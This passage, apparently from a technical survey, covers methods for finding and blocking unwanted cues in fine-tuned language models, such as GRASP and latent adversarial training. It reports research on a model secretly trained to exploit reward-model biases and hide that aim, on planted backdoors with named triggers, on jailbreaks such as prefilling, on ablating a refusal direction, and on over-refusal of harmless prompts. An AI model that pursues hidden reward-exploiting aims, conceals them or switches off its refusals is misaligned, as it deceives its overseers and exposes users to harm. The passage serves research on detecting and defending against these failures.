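3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every training step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along the recorded directions: g′ = g − (u₁ᵀgv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ.

To explain why the largest part should be the trait, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues divide the gradient for each training example i into three pieces:

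gᵢ = αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ + μ_T + ξᵢ

The first piece teaches the trait, the second is the average push towards the task, and the third is whatever is particular to that example. They make three assumptions:

- **The trait is coherent.** Every example pushes the weights along the same directions, u_S and v_S. Only the strength αᵢ varies, with an average of ᾱ.
- **The task is complex.** Its average push μ_T is spread about evenly over r_T separate parts. The individual pieces ξᵢ are independent, average to zero and have a typical size of at most τ.
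- **The trait is surprising.** The original model does not expect it to accompany the task, so learning it takes a large push. This makes ᾱ much larger than both ‖μ_T‖, the size of the task's average push, and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples.

Under these assumptions, they prove that

|u₁·u_S| × |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖/(ᾱ√r_T) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

The left side is 1 when GRASP has found the trait's directions exactly. The second term on the right shrinks when the trait is stronger or the task has more parts. The last term is proportional to τ/(ᾱ√N) and shrinks as the number of examples grows.

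For example, suppose the trait's push is five times as strong as the task's, the task has 25 parts, and there are enough examples to ignore the last term. The match is then at least 1 − 2/(5 × 5) = 0.92. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task has four parts, the bound is 1 − 2/2 = 0, so it does not guarantee any match.

GRASP still blocks the largest part when the bound is useless, and that part could belong to the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore recommend checking that one part clearly dominates. In their two smaller experiments, the largest σ averaged 2.3 and 2.8 times the second, while later values decreased gradually. This check can't show whether the dominant part is unwanted, so they also suggest having a person inspect it.

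The third assumption may not hold in the 1,000-question example. Many assistants already tend to agree with users, so learning to copy a user's guess may change them only slightly. The largest change could then be something else, such as learning the format of the answers.

### Blocking new reliance without removing the concept

Erasure methods such as LEACE remove a concept from the activations, including what the model learned about it before fine-tuning. GRASP only prevents fine-tuning from making the model depend more on the concept. For example, a coding model may need to represent malicious intent to recognise an attack, even though its own answers should not be malicious.

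The number uᵀWv measures how strongly the weights connect the input direction v to the output direction u. Suppose it is 0.4 in the original model and ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 1.5. Removing u from the activations reduces the connection's effect to zero, whereas GRASP keeps the number close to 0.4 and so preserves the model's earlier knowledge.

The number can still change slightly, because common training algorithms rescale gradients before applying them. In a small model tested by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, the blocked directions accounted for an average of 72% of the length of the weight change in normal fine-tuning and 1.5% with GRASP.

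For the same reason, GRASP cannot correct a fault the model already had. If the original model copies wrong guesses, GRASP may stop fine-tuning from strengthening that tendency but won't remove it.

### How well GRASP works

In the largest experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code. They asked each resulting model eight general questions, 100 times per question, and used a language model to judge whether the answers were misaligned. The intended task was to write insecure code, so a higher rate of insecure code counts as better performance.

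They compared GRASP with two methods that use labels. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) removes labelled concepts from the activations during training. One version of CAFT takes these concepts from principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and the other takes them from a sparse autoencoder. The second method blocks gradients as GRASP does, but finds the direction by comparing activations on answers judged aligned with activations on answers judged misaligned. The table gives percentages. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

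| Method | Misaligned, excluding incoherent answers | Misaligned, all answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

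With GRASP, none of the 800 answers in this test were misaligned, and the model kept 98% of normal fine-tuning's task performance. GRASP needed a third epoch to reach zero, but further training did not bring the misalignment back, whereas it did with the labelled direction. The true rate of misaligned answers could still be as high as about 0.4%, even if we treat the answers as independent.

The second experiment fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% (about 22 of 800) to 0.5% (4 of 800). The model's score for following the style of the training data on medical questions was 2.28 out of 5, the same as with normal fine-tuning. Removing the discovered direction from the activations during training left 1.3% of general answers misaligned but raised the style score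 to 2.85. Removing it only when running the finished model reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions.

The third experiment used financial advice from Reddit, with 2,385 right-leaning documents and 1,022 neutral ones. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the model's political slant on unrelated topics such as healthcare and immigration, on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The score was 0.336 before fine-tuning, 0.473 after normal fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP, so GRASP prevented a little over half of the shift.

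The model fine-tuned with GRASP also gave more substantial financial advice than the one fine-tuned normally, scoring 0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77. But the original model scored 1.69, so both kinds of fine-tuning made the advice worse. Overall, the results are good evidence that GRASP can limit an unwanted shift, but weaker evidence that it preserves a useful skill.

In all three experiments, the researchers knew which trait to measure. GRASP found its directions without labels, but it did not name the trait. A developer who had never thought of political slant might not know whether it had been blocked.

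### Searching for an aim instead of a cue

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's unwanted aim without knowing what to look for. They trained a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it.

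They first trained the model on generated documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. It began to exploit the other five too, as well as new biases that it read about in a prompt, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of exploiting such biases. Further training taught it to keep this aim secret when questioned.

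Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its weights and training data, but one of them could not use sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only send prompts to the model. To succeed, a team had to identify the aim and more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | What led to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
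| 2 | Autoencoder features and prompts that exposed odd behaviour | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Prompts that exposed key terms, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4, without weights or data | Not found | More than 14 | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the documents about the biases, which made up one in 10,000 of the general training texts they received. Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features responded to discussions of reward-model biases, and the training texts that activated it most were the documents about the biases.

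Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer, using words like "I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study of their biases. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when another search, for a made-up person's name, found one of the generated documents. The name search worked only because these documents kept reusing the same names.

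Team 4 noticed strange behaviour but identified fewer than 15% of the biases. Without the training data, it could not rule out that the developers had trained each behaviour directly.

Team 1's speed may not be strong evidence for sparse autoencoders, because the researchers later found a simpler method. They used the same sentence as a query in a search that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the incriminating documents came 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so the feature may have responded only to text about AI behaviour and not revealed anything the model was hiding.

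In follow-up tests, autoencoders also worked where the document search usually failed. For example, the researchers used them to find relevant features from conversations in which the model exploited a bias without mentioning it. They also found that, of the 83 features active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, two concerned reward-model biases. However, the researchers already knew the answer, so it is unclear whether a new investigator would have run the same tests.

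The training data described the biases explicitly, which also made the task easier than a real audit might be. A model could instead acquire an aim by being rewarded for many ordinary-looking answers, and a team would then have no document about the aim to find.

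## Latent adversarial training against failures nobody has named

*Latent adversarial training* searches for changes to a model's activations that make the model fail, and trains the model to answer correctly despite them. Unlike feature inspection, it doesn't give a developer anything to read and judge.

### From inputs to activations

Ordinary adversarial training works on inputs. For each training example, it searches for a small change to the input that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible. The model then trains on the altered input with the correct answer, and the search repeats on the updated model. For a photograph, the change may be a slight adjustment to every pixel. Text is harder because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that searching over real text during training often takes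 too much computation. Researchers therefore often perturb the *embeddings*, the numbers a language model looks up for each token before its first layer.

Such a search only finds failures it can reach. Slight adjustments to pixels will never produce a sticker in the corner of a photograph, so a model that reacts badly to stickers keeps that fault. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the search to a layer inside the model. Let f be the part of the model up to that layer and g the part after it. Training looks for parameters θ that achieve

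min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct answer, L the loss, δᵢ the perturbation and ε the limit on its size. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The inner search computes how the loss responds to δᵢ and moves δᵢ a little in the direction that raises it. If δᵢ is now longer than ε, the search shrinks it back to that length. It repeats this several times.
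2. The outer update holds δᵢ fixed and changes the model's parameters to lower the loss.

Suppose the activation is (2, 1), and the later layers compute the score 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, where any positive score gives the right answer. With ε = 1, the most harmful perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the score to 5. With ε = 2, the search could lower it to 0.

Casper and colleagues reasoned that deeper layers represent concepts more compactly than inputs do, so an internal state that triggers a failure may be easier to find than an input that does. The search also covers some states that no input can produce.

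The developer has to choose which layer to perturb and ε, the limit on the perturbation's size. Casper and colleagues got their best results on language models from early layers, the third of 24 in one model and the fourth of 32 in another. They found the size of the perturbation hard to interpret or to choose on principle. Later papers perturb several layers, with very different settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs the embeddings and three layers, with a limit of 6 and 16 search steps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) perturbs four layers, with a limit of 2 and 8 steps.

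### The first evidence

Casper and colleagues tested the method on failures it had not trained against by fine-tuning three models on data that planted *backdoors* (also called trojans), behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then fine-tuned each model again on clean data, with perturbations to the input, perturbations to a hidden layer, or random perturbations to the same layer. For text, they applied the input perturbations to the embeddings.

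| Task | Planted backdoors | Other failures tested |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | Four small patches and four natural features, each tied to a wrong label | 18 kinds of image attack absent from training |
| Deciding whether a text describes an injury | Eight sentences with the wrong label, each repeated 250 times | Misleading texts written by people |
| Writing replies | Eight keywords, each followed by a memorised nonsense sentence | Undesirable replies learned in the first stage |

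Casper and colleagues ran each method with several perturbation sizes and saved the model at several points in each run. They plotted ordinary performance against robustness and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. On photographs, latent training produced all the best trade-offs. Its improvement in area was 68% greater than that of input perturbations for both the unseen attacks and the patches, and 1.5% greater for the natural features. On the injury task, its improvement was 1.1% greater for the misleading texts and 1.0% greater for the backdoors.

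So the advantage was large in two comparisons and tiny in three. It was tiny for the natural features, which are the most similar of these triggers to an unwanted cue such as a background.

The results for writing replies were mixed. Casper and colleagues used the same eight keywords with two datasets, and latent training removed the backdoors better on one, while embedding perturbations worked better on the other, BeaverTails. With some settings, all three kinds of perturbation made a backdoor stronger, even though the trigger never appeared in the clean data. Input perturbations also left most of the saved image models more vulnerable to the unseen attacks than before.

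The tuning is a further weakness. Casper and colleagues chose the layer for both robustness and ordinary performance, and their published comparison of layers on the injury task used the same misleading texts as the main test. A developer who doesn't know the failure has no such test. Choosing the settings may therefore require labels for the problem even though the training doesn't, as with *Just Train Twice*.

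### Steering towards a known bad behaviour

The search described so far is *untargeted*, since any wrong answer will do. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for language models. Each training prompt comes with a wanted reply c, such as a refusal, and an unwanted reply r, such as instructions for making a weapon. The search looks for a perturbation that lowers

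−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

where P is the probability the perturbed model gives to a reply. This makes the unwanted reply likely and the wanted one unlikely. The outer update then lowers the same expression with c and r exchanged, plus a loss on harmless requests without any perturbation, which helps to preserve normal behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt's tokens, usually at four evenly spaced layers.

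They tried this on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that a secret trigger made each model write harmful replies. The training data contained examples of harmful text but not the trigger. A reward model scored the replies to prompts with the trigger, with higher scores for safer replies. The table compares ordinary preference training with the same training plus latent perturbations for four of the five models.

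| Trigger | Before | Preference training | With latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

Preference training alone strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model. When training included approximate reconstructions of the trigger, that model still scored −12.74 without latent perturbations, but 2.43 with them.

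This is much stronger evidence than the earlier backdoor results, but the developer also had to know what the bad behaviour looked like, though not what triggered it. That knowledge seems to matter. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the targeted and untargeted versions on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The untargeted version was comparable or slightly worse against most of them, and much worse against two kinds.

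Targeted training also did well against jailbreaks that were not used in training. In one of them, prefilling, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. This worked on Llama-3-8B 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after training with both embedding and latent perturbations. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 61.3% with the perturbations and 63.9% with refusal training alone.

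Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found larger side effects in *Latent Personality Alignment*. In their tests, the standard targeted method cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 75.4% to 45.8%, and cut Llama-2-7B's rate of useful answers to harmless requests from 78% to 13%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a fall from only 97.6% to 96.2% on Llama-2-7B, using harmless requests they had generated themselves. Developers should therefore measure side effects on several independent tests.

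### Training on traits in place of harms

Le and colleagues also tested whether training could work without examples of the harm. They used 66 short statements about personality and searched for perturbations that pushed the model to give the wrong response to each. For example, a model should disagree with "I insult people" even when the perturbation pushes it to agree. This training lowered Llama-3-8B's average failure rate on six collections of harmful requests from 6.9% to 2.6%.

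That supports the original hope that the method can help with failures absent from its training data. But the perturbations aren't enough on their own, and the developer still has to specify which behavior to train toward, if only by listing traits. When Le and colleagues reversed the desired responses, one jailbreak method succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% before training and 6% after training with the intended responses.

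Some of the gain may also come from a general reluctance to answer. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them before training, 66% after training on the statements and 99% after the standard targeted method. On the same collection of prompts, Le and colleagues had found refusal rates of 97.3% after training on the statements and 99.6% after the standard method, so the 66% may depend on the model or the settings.

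### What the training does to refusal inside the model

If latent training removed a harmful tendency thoroughly, small edits to the finished model should not bring it back. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared the ordinary chat model with two versions trained further, one with perturbed embeddings and one with untargeted perturbations at the fourth layer.

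For each version, Abbas and colleagues recorded activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and measured how the differences within pairs were spread across directions. In the latent version, the two largest components accounted for about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the chat model and 49% in the embedding version. The representation of refusal had become more concentrated, although they had expected the perturbations to scatter it over many directions.

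They then took the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless instructions as a refusal direction and projected it out of the model's activations, much as null-space projection removes a cue. After this edit, the latent version still refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, the chat model 20.4% and the embedding version 38.1%. The gap between the first two is small enough to be chance, but latent training clearly gave no protection against this edit. The direction taken from the latent version was also the most effective against all three models.

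The study covers only one old model and one kind of edit, but it suggests that latent training can reorganise a behaviour while leaving it easy to switch off. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar results when removing dangerous knowledge. After ordinary removal methods, repeated training on just two examples of the removed material recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance. When the same methods included latent perturbations, it recovered 59.9%.

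### Why this is not discovery

Abbas and colleagues could examine refusal because they already knew they wanted to study it. Latent training does not identify anything by itself. Its search produces a separate list of numbers for each training example, which the training needs only for the next few updates. The numbers have no label and may describe a state that no input could cause.

Latent adversarial training gives a developer only a changed model, whereas SHIFT and UNMASK both produce something a person can check. If the model still fails, the developer cannot tell whether the search missed the cause or found it and failed to train it away. Nobody can review what the training suppressed, which is also true of the methods based on errors and clusters. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that one perturbation shared by many examples might be easier to interpret, but they did not try it.

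### A cue that helps the model

The planted backdoors had nothing to do with the task and, on photographs, led directly to wrong labels, whereas an unwanted cue usually leads to the right label. In the 1,000-question example, copying the guess produces the right letter 950 times. The search looks for perturbations that produce a wrong letter, so its objective doesn't count copying as a failure on those 950 questions.

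The perturbations may even encourage the model to rely on the guess. Suppose the guess is always right during training, and the model has one signal for its reading of the question and another for the guess, each equal to 1 when it supports the correct answer. A model that uses only its reading has weights (1, 0), and one that relies equally on both has weights (0.5, 0.5), but both score 1. A perturbation of length ε can lower the score by up to ε times the length of the weight vector, which is ε for the first model and only 0.71ε for the second. Training against perturbations therefore favours the model that half relies on the guess. When the guess is wrong, its signal is −1, so that model's score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which favours neither answer.

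The same arithmetic would push a model that only copies towards reading, since (0, 1) is as fragile as (1, 0). So latent training might weaken complete reliance on a cue, but there is no reason to expect it to eliminate that reliance.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proved a general version of this for linear models and tested it on image classifiers. They took ten networks trained against input perturbations of limited total length, the same kind of limit that Sheshadri and colleagues use for activations, and fitted a new last layer to each on the bird photographs. All ten lost more accuracy than normally trained networks when the background did not match the bird. The same was true of six of ten other networks, which were trained with a limit on the change to each pixel.

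The type of limit matters because a limit on each number lets the search disturb both signals fully at once. In the example above, such a search lowers both models' scores by ε, so using the guess gives no protection. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found on artificial data that this kind of perturbation can reduce reliance on a cue if the cue is only moderately reliable or if the intended feature is easier to detect. Both kinds of perturbation could increase reliance when the cue was right 95% of the time and easier to detect than the intended feature, a description that fits a letter in a prompt well.

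None of these experiments perturbed hidden layers, so they are indirect evidence about latent training. But the argument about weights applies to any layer where the cue and the intended feature have separate signals. I don't expect the untargeted method to remove a cue that usually helps. A developer who tries it should test the model on the conflict examples before and after training.

The targeted version can do more, but only where the wanted and unwanted replies differ. On the 950 questions with a correct guess, both replies are the same letter, so the training has no difference to use. The developer would have to use the 50 conflict examples or write a script to make more, and that requires naming the cue. Le and colleagues used some statements about sycophancy, but they tested jailbreaks and general ability, not agreement with wrong guesses.

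### Reasoning strategies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used latent adversarial training against a reasoning strategy. The nearest work, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), tested models that do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of words, but did not train them to resist being misled. These models were generally easier to mislead than models that write out a chain of thought, and misleading numbers placed before the question were especially disruptive.

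In a targeted version, the wanted reply could be a derivation and the unwanted one a justification of the user's guess, both ending in the same final letter. That would avoid the problem of identical answers, but the developer would need written examples of each strategy and a reliable way to tell them apart. The training would also reward the model for writing text that looks like a derivation, whether or not the derivation produced the answer. Because Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt, their search might miss a strategy that the model adopts halfway through a long solution.

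## What discovery must assume and how to check that a cue is gone

Every method that finds unwanted cues not named in advance must rely on some assumption about how such cues differ from the task, because training data alone cannot determine which of two predictive properties the developers want.

### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose a dataset has a yes-or-no answer and two yes-or-no properties, X₁ and X₂. Each property matches the answer in 80% of examples, and their errors are independent. Both then match in 64% of examples, only X₁ in 16%, only X₂ in 16%, and neither in 4%. Swapping X₁ and X₂ leaves these proportions unchanged, so the data gives no reason to call one the cue rather than the other.

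Unequal reliability does not help. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, constructed an example in which X₁ matches the answer 75% of the time and X₂ 85%. The data comes in equal parts from two sources, and two different explanations fit it:

| Explanation | Property | Match in source A | Match in source B | Match overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ determines the answer | X₁ | 75% | 75% | 75% |
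| | X₂ | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| X₂ determines the answer | X₁ | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | X₂ | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Under both explanations, both properties match the answer in 63.75% of examples, only X₁ matches in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Someone who knows the source of each example can see which property has a constant relationship with the answer. Without the sources, the data would look the same under both explanations, so collecting more of it can't distinguish them. Lin and colleagues proved that any dataset of this general kind has an alternative explanation with different wanted features.

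They tested this with coloured digits. In one version, shape determined the answer and colour was the cue. In the other, colour determined the answer and shape was the cue. In the test data, the cue matched the answer only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Knows the sources | Shape wanted | Colour wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
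| *Learning from Failure* | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which one classifier is the best choice in every source. EIIL is similar, but first uses a standard model to infer the sources. EIIL relied on shape in both versions, which in the second meant discarding the feature that the task depended on. Someone who saw only the first version might wrongly conclude that it had discovered the cue.

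A relationship can be constant across sources and still be one the developers don't want the model to use. If users' guesses were right 95% of the time in every source, a method that looks for constant relationships would have no basis for rejecting them.

### What extra information can add

Lin and colleagues' method uses extra information about each example, such as its date or location, to divide the data into artificial sources. They proved that this identifies the wanted features under two main conditions. First, the extra information must not help predict the answer once the wanted features are known. Second, for every cue, at least one division of the data must change the cue's relationship with the answer.

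In the 1,000-question example, suppose half the guesses come from experts, who are right 99% of the time, and half from novices, who are right 91% of the time. A record of who wrote each prompt could then show that guesses are more reliable in one group than the other, even if nobody had noticed that the prompts contained guesses. But if both groups were always right, no way of dividing the prompts would show a difference in reliability.

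Lin and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise smiles in CelebA, with gender as the cue. Standard training reached 47.6% in the worst test condition, as did their method with one extra annotation. With seven annotations, including age and eyeglasses, their method reached 67.3%. Invariant risk minimisation, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%. So the extra information can replace much of the labelling, provided someone chooses information that varies with the cue. For graph data, *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) sets out minimal assumptions for working without source labels or extra information.

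### Why features are not unique either

A similar problem affects methods that try to split data into its underlying properties. A *disentangled* representation has a separate number for each property, so changing an object's size changes one number and changing its brightness changes another. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

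For example, let size z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent and follow the standard bell curve. Now define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The quantities a and b, each of which mixes size with brightness, are also independent and follow the same bell curve. The images could equally well have come from them, so no method can determine from the images alone which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to any set of independent properties with continuous distributions.

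*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that favours the right answer. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well models separated the properties. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels.

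### When pairs of texts are enough

Sparse autoencoders assume that each activation contains only a few features, but that doesn't guarantee that each feature matches one concept. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) proved such a guarantee for a variant that learns from pairs of texts, without labels for what changed between them. For example, one text might describe a pretty pink round matte frame and the other an ugly grey round metallic frame. The autoencoder receives only the difference between their activations and must account for it with as few changes as possible.

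The guarantee has three main requirements:

- The activations represent concepts linearly, so each concept's change adds its own direction to the difference.
- The directions of the changing concepts are independent, which means there cannot be more of them than there are numbers in an activation.
- The pairs are varied enough. For every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them change all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

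Under these conditions, the method recovers each concept's direction, but not its scale or its order in the list. Without the pressure towards few changes, it might recover only mixtures of concepts. The third requirement still allows every pair to differ in all but one of the concepts.

It still excludes the hardest version of the 1,000-question example, in which the guess is always right. The guess then always matches the answer, so no pair of prompts changes one without the other. The 50 conflict examples would provide such pairs, but the proof does not strictly cover a choice among four letters, because that choice isn't continuous. Even a perfect result is a list of unnamed directions, and a person must pick out the unwanted one.

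### What each method uses in place of a name

| Assumption about the cue | Example method | A case where it picks out the task |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns it early | *Learning from Failure* | The task is to name a digit's colour and the cue is its shape. The network learns the colour first. |
| It causes errors | *Just Train Twice* | A good first model fails mainly on questions with a wrong answer key. Extra weight on them discourages reading. |
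| It shapes the clusters | *Let Samples Speak* | Some landbirds carry the label "waterbird" by mistake. Their shape places them near other landbirds, so the method treats shape as the cue. |
| It dominates the weight change | GRASP | The model already copies guesses, so fine-tuning mostly teaches it the task. |
| It looks irrelevant to a judge | SHIFT | The judge doesn't know that layers of cells show how mature an ovarian follicle is, and removes that feature. |

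There is direct evidence that the assumption can be backwards for weight changes. Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned three language models on four classification datasets in *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026). Like GRASP, their method splits each weight change into parts ordered by size, but it keeps the largest parts and discards the rest. Keeping 5% to 20% of the parts reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On CivilComments, discarding the largest parts instead made accuracy collapse faster than the gap closed.

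In these models, then, the largest parts seem to have served the task, so GRASP would have risked blocking it. Both results can be right. Sun and Troitskii changed all the weights freely, and the pattern did not appear when they used LoRA, the compact form of fine-tuning that GRASP relies on. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also chose datasets that plausibly met GRASP's conditions. A developer with a new dataset doesn't know which pattern to expect.

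### An independent test of the corrections

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on image classifiers in April 2026, with very little data and very strong cues. Two were group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The other three use explanations of the classifier's behaviour:

- *P-ClArC* estimates the cue's direction in the activations from labelled examples and projects it out.
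- *RR-ClArC* estimates the same direction, then fine-tunes the classifier with a penalty for responding to it.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) edits each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has really changed. If it has not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

Four of the five datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the versions shown below, the cue matched the answer 98% of the time, so each conflict group had only eight training and two validation images. Follicles is a medical dataset with a naturally occurring cue. The table gives the average of the four group accuracies, in percent. Methods that needed group labels received correct ones.

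| Dataset: task (cue) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling: smile (opacity of a watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond: hair colour (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17: tumour (hospital's colour tint) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
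| Follicles: maturity (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The study also tested versions of the first four datasets in which the cue was tied to only one of the answers, making nine comparisons in all. CFKD came first in four of the five in the table and in two of the other four. But on the second version of Camelyon17, it left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The comparison also put DFR at a disadvantage, because DFR mostly used 32 training images that the classifier had already memorised instead of the held-out data that Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended.

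All the methods except CFKD needed group labels. CFKD instead needed a teacher, which in these experiments was a model trained on data with equal groups. That model stood in for a human expert, who would have to recognise the correct answer even in unusual images.

Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the group labels automatically with *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which clusters images by which features contributed to the classifier's decision. It produced usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. The labels were almost perfect on Squares, but on Smiling only 20% of the images assigned to one conflict group belonged there. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so they usually drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue would have drawn the same ones.

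SpRAy failed on Camelyon17, where its clusters followed a black bar that covered part of some images. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it did predict the answer in that sample. SpRAy may have found a real cue, though not the one the researchers had in mind. It also failed on Blond, where the clusters often followed the background colour.

### How tuning can hide the need for a name

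A method can train without labels and still need them to choose its settings. *Just Train Twice* lost much of its benefit when its developers tuned it without group labels. Sun and Troitskii call their method label-free, but for each model and dataset they reported the share of parts kept that most reduced the gap between groups. Measuring that gap requires group labels, so a developer without them would not know whether to keep 5% or 20% of the parts.

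Borrowing settings from a dataset with labels may not help much. Locatello and colleagues chose settings by one score on one dataset, then compared the resulting models with randomly chosen ones. The chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same score and dataset. That share fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score also changed.

A bad model can also pass by luck when the validation set is small. Suppose the set contains two conflict images and a classifier has a 20% chance of getting each one right. It gets both right 4% of the time. If a developer tries 50 such classifiers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%.

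Delzer and Bender found that model selection can matter a lot. On Smiling, RR-ClArC reached 68.7% with correct labels but only 57.0% with SpRAy's. Yet one of the 20 highest-ranked models trained with SpRAy's labels would have done about as well as the best model with correct labels, so the correction had worked, but the faulty validation labels led to the wrong model being chosen.

Readers of a paper on a label-free method should check which data were used to choose each setting, including when to stop training and which layer to edit. A fair test repeats those choices using only information the intended user would have, such as average accuracy or accuracy on the worst answer class.

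### Checking the corrected model

These checks require a name for the cue, even if the correction did not. A developer who used an unnamed cluster or error list has to work out which cue it represents before testing whether the model still uses that cue.

The developer should first measure accuracy on conflict examples that were not used in training or tuning. Fifty examples are barely enough, since a true accuracy of 80% could easily come out 11 percentage points too high or too low. With 500, the margin is about 3.5 points. The developer should also test examples on which the cue is right, because a model that reads the question but never chooses the guessed letter would score at least 80% on the conflict examples and 0% wherever the guess is correct.

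Next, the developer should change only the cue and see whether the model's answer changes. In the worked example, that means asking each question with each of the four guesses and with none. This separates the cue's effect from the difficulty of the questions, which a comparison of two groups cannot do. As with UNMASK's edits, someone should check that the edit removed the cue and did not change the correct answer.

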